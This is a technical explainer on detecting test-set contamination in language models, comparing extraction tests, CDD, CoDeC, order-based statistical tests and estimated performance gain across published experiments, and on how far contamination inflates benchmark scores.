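To know how often a model has seen an item, researchers have to plant the item in the training data. *No Memorization, No Detection*, a study from March 2026, did this using Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and items from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH. For GSM8K, 300 problems served as ordinary training data, 100 as contamination, and 100 as unseen controls. The contaminating problems appeared 0, 1, 5 or 10 times in the training set. Most models made three passes over the set, so ten copies meant 30 exposures, but some made 20 passes. The study covers 144 combinations of settings.

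It also varied the number of parameters trained in each model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA, a widely used method that needs less computing power, freezes the model and trains a small number of added parameters. That number depends on a setting called the rank. For the largest model, LoRA at rank 8 trained 0.19% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and LoRA at rank 256 trained about 6% as many.

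The study tested a detector called CDD, which looks for repetitive output. CDD has the model answer a question once by greedy decoding and 50 times by random sampling. It then computes the share of sampled answers that are within a few token edits of the greedy one (at most five for a 100-token answer). A high share suggests recitation. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that CDD and perplexity each classified correctly for the 410-million-parameter model after three passes. Guessing would give 50%.

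| Fine-tuning method | CDD, 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | Perplexity, 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 58 | 63 | 78 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 50 | 59 | 92 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Full | 50 | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With rank-8 LoRA, CDD failed even after 30 exposures, and the result held in nine runs with different random selections of problems. Perplexity was 78% accurate in the same setting, so the training had changed the model detectably. In one example from the study, the rank-8 model had learned GSM8K's way of setting out arithmetic but wrote a different solution each time, whereas the fully fine-tuned model repeated the same one.

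More training could make up for a low rank. After 20 passes over ten copies, CDD was right 92% of the time for the rank-8 version of the largest model. Accuracy also rose with model size. With rank 256 and the same amount of training, it was 64% for the smallest model, 76.5% for the middle one and 92.5% for the largest. With one copy and three passes, CDD's accuracy never exceeded 53% on any of the three benchmarks.

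These results are only indirect evidence about extraction. CDD does not compare the output with the true solution, so it would flag a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer. It could also miss a model that recites the solution under greedy decoding but gives varied outputs under random sampling. The study reports no exact-match rates. It also used the best threshold for each method, which can raise accuracy a few points above 50% by luck, so the 58% for perplexity is weak evidence that the method does better than chance.

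The conditions favoured detection in one respect. Even with a single copy, the planted problems made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set, whereas a benchmark is a tiny fraction of a pre-training corpus.

### Copies in another order, format or language

A model can also memorise an item but fail to reproduce it because the tester's prompt doesn't match the copy in the training data. This happened with GPT-3.5 on the Diabetes table, where it had memorised at least part of most rows but not their order. The same happens if items enter the corpus one at a time, for example when people discuss individual problems on a forum. Prompting with the previous benchmark item then doesn't work, though prompting with part of the item itself still can.

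Formatting changes can interfere with either kind of prompt. Zawalski and colleagues found that added labels or altered spacing lowered their own measure of contamination even for text in the training data. They advise testing only the part of an item that is certain to have appeared in training, such as the question without the label "Question:".

Exact match misses contamination by paraphrases and translations, because the original wording may never have been in the training data. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on English training data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the evaluation items in Arabic. With all the items included, accuracy on the English MMLU rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral, from 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama, from 22.0% to 28.4% for Gemma and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen.

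Two tests in English mostly missed the exposure. In one, the models had to fill in a hidden answer option and rarely recovered its text. The other used token probabilities and had an AUC between 0.33 and 0.44 on MMLU, worse than guessing. An extraction test would have the same problem, because a model that had memorised the Arabic would have to translate it back into the exact English wording.

The leaked items may not account for all of the increase in scores. Gemma started below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and the Arabic questions gave the models extra practice with the format. Arabic translations of questions outside the test would have been a useful control.

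### Training after the contamination

Later training can stop a model from reproducing text it could once reproduce. DeepSeek made two of its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math on the output of a stronger model. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. Anand found that the distilled version completed 2.6%. After comparison with other model families, 0.2% to 3.4% of problems still showed recall specific to the distilled models, depending on the prefix length and the model.

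Anand suggests that a distilled model may keep the benefit of contamination while losing the ability to recite, but describes the result as "consistent with, not proof of, a false negative". The experiment did not measure whether the distilled models still had an advantage on the leaked problems. Anand also cites research which found that later reinforcement learning can hide the signs of contamination.

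Sometimes a model has memorised a text and only the chat format prevents it from reproducing it. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gave the true next token the highest probability. It did so at 74% of positions when the prompt was plain text, but at only 1.6% when the same text was in a user's message. The figure was 73% when the text was placed at the start of the model's own reply for it to continue, but some providers no longer let users write the start of a reply. A low ratio obtained through an ordinary chat interface is therefore very weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

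### Extraction on models with known training data

Lau and colleagues also compared several detection methods on 11 base models with public training data, from the GPT-Neo, Pythia, RWKV-4 and OLMo families. The seen datasets were parts of the models' training corpora, and the unseen ones were newer than those corpora. They used 100 documents from each dataset and gave each dataset one score per model, so the AUC here is the probability that a seen dataset scores higher than an unseen one.

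Their extraction test was a graded version of Carlini and colleagues' procedure. Each model received 50 tokens and generated the next 50 by greedy decoding. The score was the number of correct tokens before the first mistake, divided by 50, so a continuation that first went wrong at the 31st token scored 0.6.

The extraction test had a mean AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the method that Lau and colleagues propose. At thresholds intended to flag at most 5% of unseen datasets, the extraction test detected 51 of 129 combinations of a model and a seen dataset, and their method detected 116. Extraction was barely better than guessing on the two OLMo models, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.54. It gave high scores only on repetitive, template-like text such as code from GitHub.

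Even 0.73 may overstate how much memorisation the extraction test detected. The seen and unseen datasets differ in style and subject, and a classifier given only the texts, with no language model output, reached 0.72. Lau and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, fine-tuning each of 14 models for one pass on a random selection from 16 newer datasets. In this experiment, the extraction test had an AUC of 0.76 and their own method had 0.86.

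Because the selection was random, differences between the datasets can't explain those figures. The extraction test therefore does detect exposure, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it found only 31% of the seen datasets, compared with 68% for the new method. The models had also just trained on these few datasets, which should make the datasets easier to detect than ones that are a small part of a pre-training corpus.

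### When context helps and when it hurts

The method builds on CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, which Zawalski and colleagues developed. For each item $x$, CoDeC computes the average log-probability of its tokens twice, once with the item alone and once with another item from the same dataset placed in front of it. If $\Delta(x)$ is the second figure minus the first, the score of a dataset with $N$ items is

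$$S_{\text{CoDeC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\Delta(x_i) < 0\right]$$

This is the share of items that become less predictable with context. Pythia 1.4B had not trained on GSM8K, and it predicted a problem about boys and girls in a class better after a problem about ticket prices, because the two share a style. It had trained on arXiv abstracts, and it predicted a physics abstract worse after another physics abstract. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that the added example disrupts the model's recall and teaches it nothing about a style it already knows.

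Nearly all training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all unseen ones below 60%, with a dataset-level AUC of 99.9% across 13 models. CoDeC also detects some contamination that extraction misses. Training a model on paraphrases of MMLU sharply raised its score on the original questions. But training on one part of MMLU also raised the score on questions that the model had not seen. A high CoDeC score therefore shows familiarity with a kind of text and cannot replace a count of leaked items.

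CoDeC needs token probabilities. Lau and colleagues adapted the idea to models that return only text, by checking whether the context changes the model's first choice at a given position. A change from wrong to right means the context helped, and a change from right to wrong means it hurt. The score is

$$S = \frac{\text{positions where the context hurt}}{\text{positions where it helped or hurt}}$$

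In their example with Pythia-410M, context helped at 2 positions in a patent from the training data and hurt at 11, so the share of changed positions where it hurt was 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, a share of 0.09. Only about a tenth of positions change, so the method tests at most 16 per document, chosen where the few preceding tokens also occur in the context. The context comes from the three most similar documents in the dataset.

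Lau and colleagues tried the method on five recent models through their public interfaces and got no clear result. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had very probably been in the training data scored about the same as text from 2026. Lau and colleagues think that strong models predict ordinary text so well without context that adding context can change their predictions at only a few positions.

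The preceding-items test supplies context from the same dataset to encourage recall, and may avoid the disruption because it keeps the items in their original order. CoDeC uses randomly chosen context, so the model was probably never trained on that combination of texts.

In an experiment relevant to this explanation, Lau and colleagues compared random context with the text just before each document, using two small models. The AUC was 0.72 in both cases. If the preceding text had helped the models recall seen documents, the score would have separated seen from unseen text less well. But neighbouring documents in a dataset may not have been neighbours during training, so the experiment does not test context that the model memorised together with the target.

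CoDeC also counts any fall in probability, however slight, even though a model can become slightly less confident in an item and still reproduce it. A sensible precaution is to run a partial-prompt test both with and without the preceding items. If the model completes more items without them, the context is probably interfering.

### Comparing the released order with shuffled orders

There is better evidence that models learn the order of a benchmark. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the probability that a model gives to a benchmark in its released order with the probability of shuffled versions. If the items were in random order to begin with, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer that order. With $m$ shuffles, the p-value is

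$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more probable than the released order}}{m + 1}$$

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the released order, the p-value is 1%. A much smaller p-value would require an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring items. In each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the released order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across the blocks is greater than zero.

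"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" planted ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items, in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Its statistical test missed the three sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. For the seven that appeared at least ten times, the p-values were below $10^{-10}$. In a further experiment, the test detected some sets that appeared twice, but the threshold for detection was around four copies.

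After enough repetition, items in the released order are more probable than the same items in a shuffled order, and the preceding-items test relies on this. But Oren and colleagues didn't compare the released order with no context at all, or check whether the model could generate the items. A slight preference for the released order, repeated across 1,000 items, can produce a tiny p-value even if none of the items is extractable. This makes the order test more sensitive than extraction, and it has a guaranteed false-positive rate. But it gives one p-value for the whole dataset, with no estimate of how many items leaked, and it requires token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

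The guarantee also depends on the released order being arbitrary, so it would fail if the items were numbered. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's separate test files are not in arbitrary order. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the test cannot detect paraphrases, copies in another format or items that leaked one at a time. The preceding-items test also misses most of these. Braun tried to avoid such problems by looking for signs of familiarity in models' internal activations, but found no reliable signal even in models trained on planted test sets.

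Oren and colleagues applied the order test to four public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, and eight benchmarks, and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given how many tests they ran. Judging by the planted test sets, these models are unlikely to have trained on many ordered copies of most of the benchmarks, though they could have trained on any number of shuffled copies.

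## Whether extraction predicts inflated scores

Sainz and colleagues speculated that a model gains nothing from training on a benchmark it has not memorised. If so, an extraction test that misses contaminated items does little harm. Otherwise, a model can have a ratio near zero and still have a badly inflated score.

### What would settle the question

A direct test needs two models that differ only in whether they trained on the benchmark. The tester runs the extraction test on the exposed model and collects the set $U$ of items that it fails to reproduce. If $A(U)$ is a model's accuracy on those items, the hypothesis predicts that

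$$A_{\text{exposed}}(U) - A_{\text{unexposed}}(U) = 0$$

If the exposed model answers 58% of these items correctly and the other model answers 50%, training added eight percentage points on items that the extraction test missed, and the hypothesis is false.

Neither Wu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results nor OpenAI's evidence on SWE-bench Verified includes such a pair of models. Several controlled experiments do compare exposed with unexposed items or models, but they measure accuracy, loss or recall of labels rather than exact reproduction of whole items. Part of the argument therefore relies on what an extraction test would probably have found.

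### Memorisation and exploitation

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, separated memorising test data from benefiting from it. They worked with BERT, an early language model that learns to fill in hidden words, and mainly with SST-5, a dataset of short texts with five sentiment labels. They pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia together with labelled SST-5 items, including half of the test items, and then fine-tuned it on the training portion. Their two measures are

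$$\text{mem} = P_{\text{seen}} - P_{\text{unseen}}, \qquad \text{expl} = F_{\text{seen}} - F_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $P$ is the model's accuracy at filling in a hidden label after pre-training, and $F$ is its accuracy on the task after fine-tuning. "Expl" stands for exploitation.

With 200 copies of the data, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was below 1, so a model can memorise labels and gain almost nothing from them.

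The timing of the contamination also mattered. When the test items appeared in the first third of pre-training, exploitation rose to as much as 17 points and exceeded measured memorisation, which counts against the hypothesis. When they appeared in the last third, the model still remembered many labels but did not exploit them. The early-contamination result is weak evidence about current models, because BERT is far smaller and exploitation varied with the random seed used in fine-tuning.

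### Long answers

On benchmarks that require long written answers, scores are closely linked to recitation, at least in small models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. The models wrote their solutions by greedy decoding, and a program checked the final answers.

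Training on up to 10 copies of the benchmark had little effect on scores. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and approached 100% with the most copies. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of its data, far more than a benchmark normally would. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, this model solved at most 0.04% of them, however many copies it had trained on.

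These results fit the hypothesis, but the models had almost no mathematical ability, so reciting the solution was practically the only way they could score. A model that can already solve half of the problems might benefit from remembering a method or a final answer without being able to recite the text, and this experiment could not detect such a benefit.

After training on one copy of the test set, nearly all the models had a lower loss on it than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. That estimate extrapolates from five small models, but it suggests that far fewer copies are needed to lower the loss than to raise the score. The score takes more copies because small errors accumulate over a long answer, as they do when a model has to reproduce a long item exactly. In the most heavily contaminated models, though, the loss fell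 so quickly along the solution that the probability of reciting all of it levelled off as the solution got longer, instead of shrinking towards zero.

Random sampling also removed much of the benefit. At 1,000 copies, scores were up to 40 times lower with ordinary random sampling (a temperature of 1) than with greedy decoding. A tester who measures extraction with greedy decoding can therefore find a high ratio for a model even if its published score came from random sampling and reflects much less recitation.

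### Multiple-choice answers

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by giving the right option a higher probability than the others, without reciting anything. A small change in probability can be enough.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured this effect. (Bordt also led the tests on tables.) They trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points, and kept 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison. They also removed near-duplicate questions, which could have carried the benefit over to the held-out set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

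| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Including four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the scores of the two larger models by more than 15 points. In the experiment with Project Gutenberg passages, a model with 3 billion parameters began to memorise text verbatim at about 32 exposures. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in the length of the texts and the amount of other training data. Still, a 1.6-billion-parameter model would probably have failed to reproduce most of the questions it had seen four times. This is the best evidence from ordinary pre-training against the hypothesis, and running an extraction test on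 the same models would be an easy way to check it.

### Forgetting and recovery

The benefit can disappear if training continues on new text. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions early in the training of their smallest model. After roughly another 12 billion tokens of new text, the model was no more accurate on questions it had seen 144 times than on held-out ones. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained.

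They found a similar decline in OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Training on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Questions spread evenly through training had a larger effect than those concentrated at the beginning or end, and popular benchmark items are likely to appear throughout a web corpus.

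The score advantage from contamination can disappear during pre-training and return during post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. By the end of this pre-training, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. The researchers then post-trained both versions on the benchmarks' training portions, which contained no test items. After this, the contaminated version led by more than two points in nearly every case, and by four at most.

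Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked answers, increased the lead only on the leaked benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also produced a lead, though a smaller one, on two comparison benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval. That suggests some real improvement, although GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so it is not fully independent of the leak.

The individual differences are small compared with their uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for two models that score around 60%, the researchers' formula gives a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points on the difference. They also trained each version only once. The evidence is mainly that the same pattern repeats across models and tasks.

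Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning could have the opposite effect. It lowered test loss in models trained on fewer than 10 copies of MATH but raised it in models trained on more, perhaps because those models forgot the solutions. Both results are a reason to test the finished model as well as the pre-trained one. Testing the finished model can still miss an advantage, since the distilled Qwen models largely stopped reciting MATH-500 but may have benefited from it anyway.

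### Gains without a copy of the question

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure on 2,048 new programming tasks. (A different Singh introduced estimated performance gain.) Each task shows an arbitrary key and four possible values, and a private list determines which value belongs to the key. A model that has not trained on the list can only guess. For each of two base models and two programming languages, Singh trained one LoRA adapter on half of the list and another on the other half, repeating each record 32 times. Every task therefore has one result from an adapter that trained on its answer and one from an adapter that did not.

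| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.51 |

The last column comes from versions of the tasks with renamed tables, columns or fields. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, but in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment it removed the gain completely. This is probably because a reworded LeakScale task still contains the key and the model has to recall only one short value, while a reworded MATH problem no longer contains the text that prompted the model to recite a long solution.

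Singh trained the adapters only to produce the answers, not the text of the tasks. A preceding-items test, which requires a model to write out the next task, would therefore almost certainly give a ratio near zero, even for the adapter that gained 10.66 points. Developers often fine-tune on questions and answers in this way, so the same could happen with a real benchmark. The size of the gain cannot be generalised to other benchmarks, because it depends on Singh's settings, including the number of repetitions and a reduced strength for each adapter.

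A model's score can rise even on items that were not in its training data in any form. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) fine-tuned models on semantic duplicates, which restate test items in different words. Accuracy on other items of the same benchmark rose by up to 22 points, and by 10 to 11 points at realistic contamination rates. The gains mostly did not extend to similar benchmarks, so the higher scores overstated the models' ability. They also found semantic duplicates of every MBPP test item in the training corpus of the Olmo models.

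### Estimated performance gain

Without a second model, a tester can only compare items, as Singh and colleagues do with their estimated performance gain (EPG). If a search flags $n_f$ of $N$ items and $A$ stands for accuracy, the gain is

$$\text{EPG} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{n_f}{N}\left(A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

A large difference on a handful of items therefore produces only a small gain. The researchers set the overlap threshold for contamination at the value that gives the highest z-score, which is the EPG divided by its standard error. This protects against noise from very small clean sets, but it also favours thresholds that happen to give large estimates.

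The estimated gain for the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. For the smaller Pythia models, lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of some benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, but there was no measurable gain. Either most of those matches were harmless or the models were too weak to benefit from them, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

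A tester could use extractable items in place of overlapping ones. The calculation needs only a list of the items the model reproduced and a record of which items it answered correctly, so it would work for a model whose training corpus is secret. Suppose a model reproduces 200 of 1,000 items. It answers 180 of those 200 correctly (90%) and 480 of the other 800 (60%), so its overall score is 66%.

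$$\text{EPG} = 66\% - 60\% = 6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The z-score is about 3.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the six-point estimate doesn't account for how hard the 200 problems are. If they are short and easy, an otherwise identical model that never trained on the benchmark might correctly answer 170 of them and 480 of the rest. That model would score 65%, so contamination would have added one point. If the 200 problems are unusually hard and the unexposed model correctly answers only 60 of them and the same 480 of the rest, it would score 54%, and contamination would have added 12 points.

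Extraction is especially likely to flag easy items, since short, predictable problems are easier both to complete and to solve. If the item includes its answer, the calculation is nearly circular, because the item counts as extractable only if the model writes the correct answer. A tester estimating the gain should therefore compare only the question text. The gain can also be underestimated, because some of the 800 remaining problems may be contaminated too. If training helped with those, the supposedly clean score of 60% is too high.

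Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a correction that takes difficulty into account. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answered item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $q_i$ the estimated probability that the item is contaminated, and $c_i$ the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without contamination. The corrected score is

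$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[q_i c_i + (1 - q_i)\,y_i\right]$$

In the example with easy problems, $q_i$ is 1 and $c_i$ is 0.85 for the 200 extractable problems, and $q_i$ is 0 for the rest. The formula correctly gives 65%.

In practice, both probabilities are hard to estimate. The researchers simulated contaminated tests with the Hubble models, which come in pairs with and without the inserted test items. When the contaminated items were hard, dropping them did not recover the true score. Two of the methods for estimating $c_i$ were off by about 20 points on MMLU when the contaminated items were all easy or all hard. For $q_i$, measures based on the model's probabilities identified MMLU items inserted 64 or 256 times almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on items inserted once. Developers, unlike outsiders, can calibrate $q_i$ by "spiking" the training data,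 which means inserting a few test items at known rates.

### Reading a ratio of 20%

A tester should subtract the extraction rate on matched controls, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* recommends, before drawing any conclusion about a score. Suppose 20% of the items remain after this correction. If the model answers all of them correctly and would otherwise have answered a share $b$ of them correctly, its score rises by $0.2(1-b)$. The increase is 20 percentage points if $b$ is zero, eight if $b$ is 60%, and two if $b$ is 90%.

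A ratio of 20% therefore matters most when comparable models usually fail the extractable items, or when the score is used to rank models only a few points apart. Recitation may not help if the test differs in format from the leaked copy, which is how Marin's developers explained the lack of any gain on GSM8K.

The 20-point upper limit covers only inflation from the extractable items. A model that reproduces 200 long problems in the same order as the benchmark file has probably trained on the whole file, and on a multiple-choice test this could also have raised its score on the other 800. Subtracting a few points would not correct the result in that case, because the full score is suspect.

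A low ratio is most reassuring when the benchmark requires long written solutions, the tester has prompted the model with the questions and looked for the solutions in its output, and the model can solve few such problems on its own. Even then, Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest that a gain of a few points is possible after post-training. For multiple-choice tests, short answers, and models fine-tuned on answers or on reworded items, scores can be inflated by ten points or more even when the ratio is only 1%.
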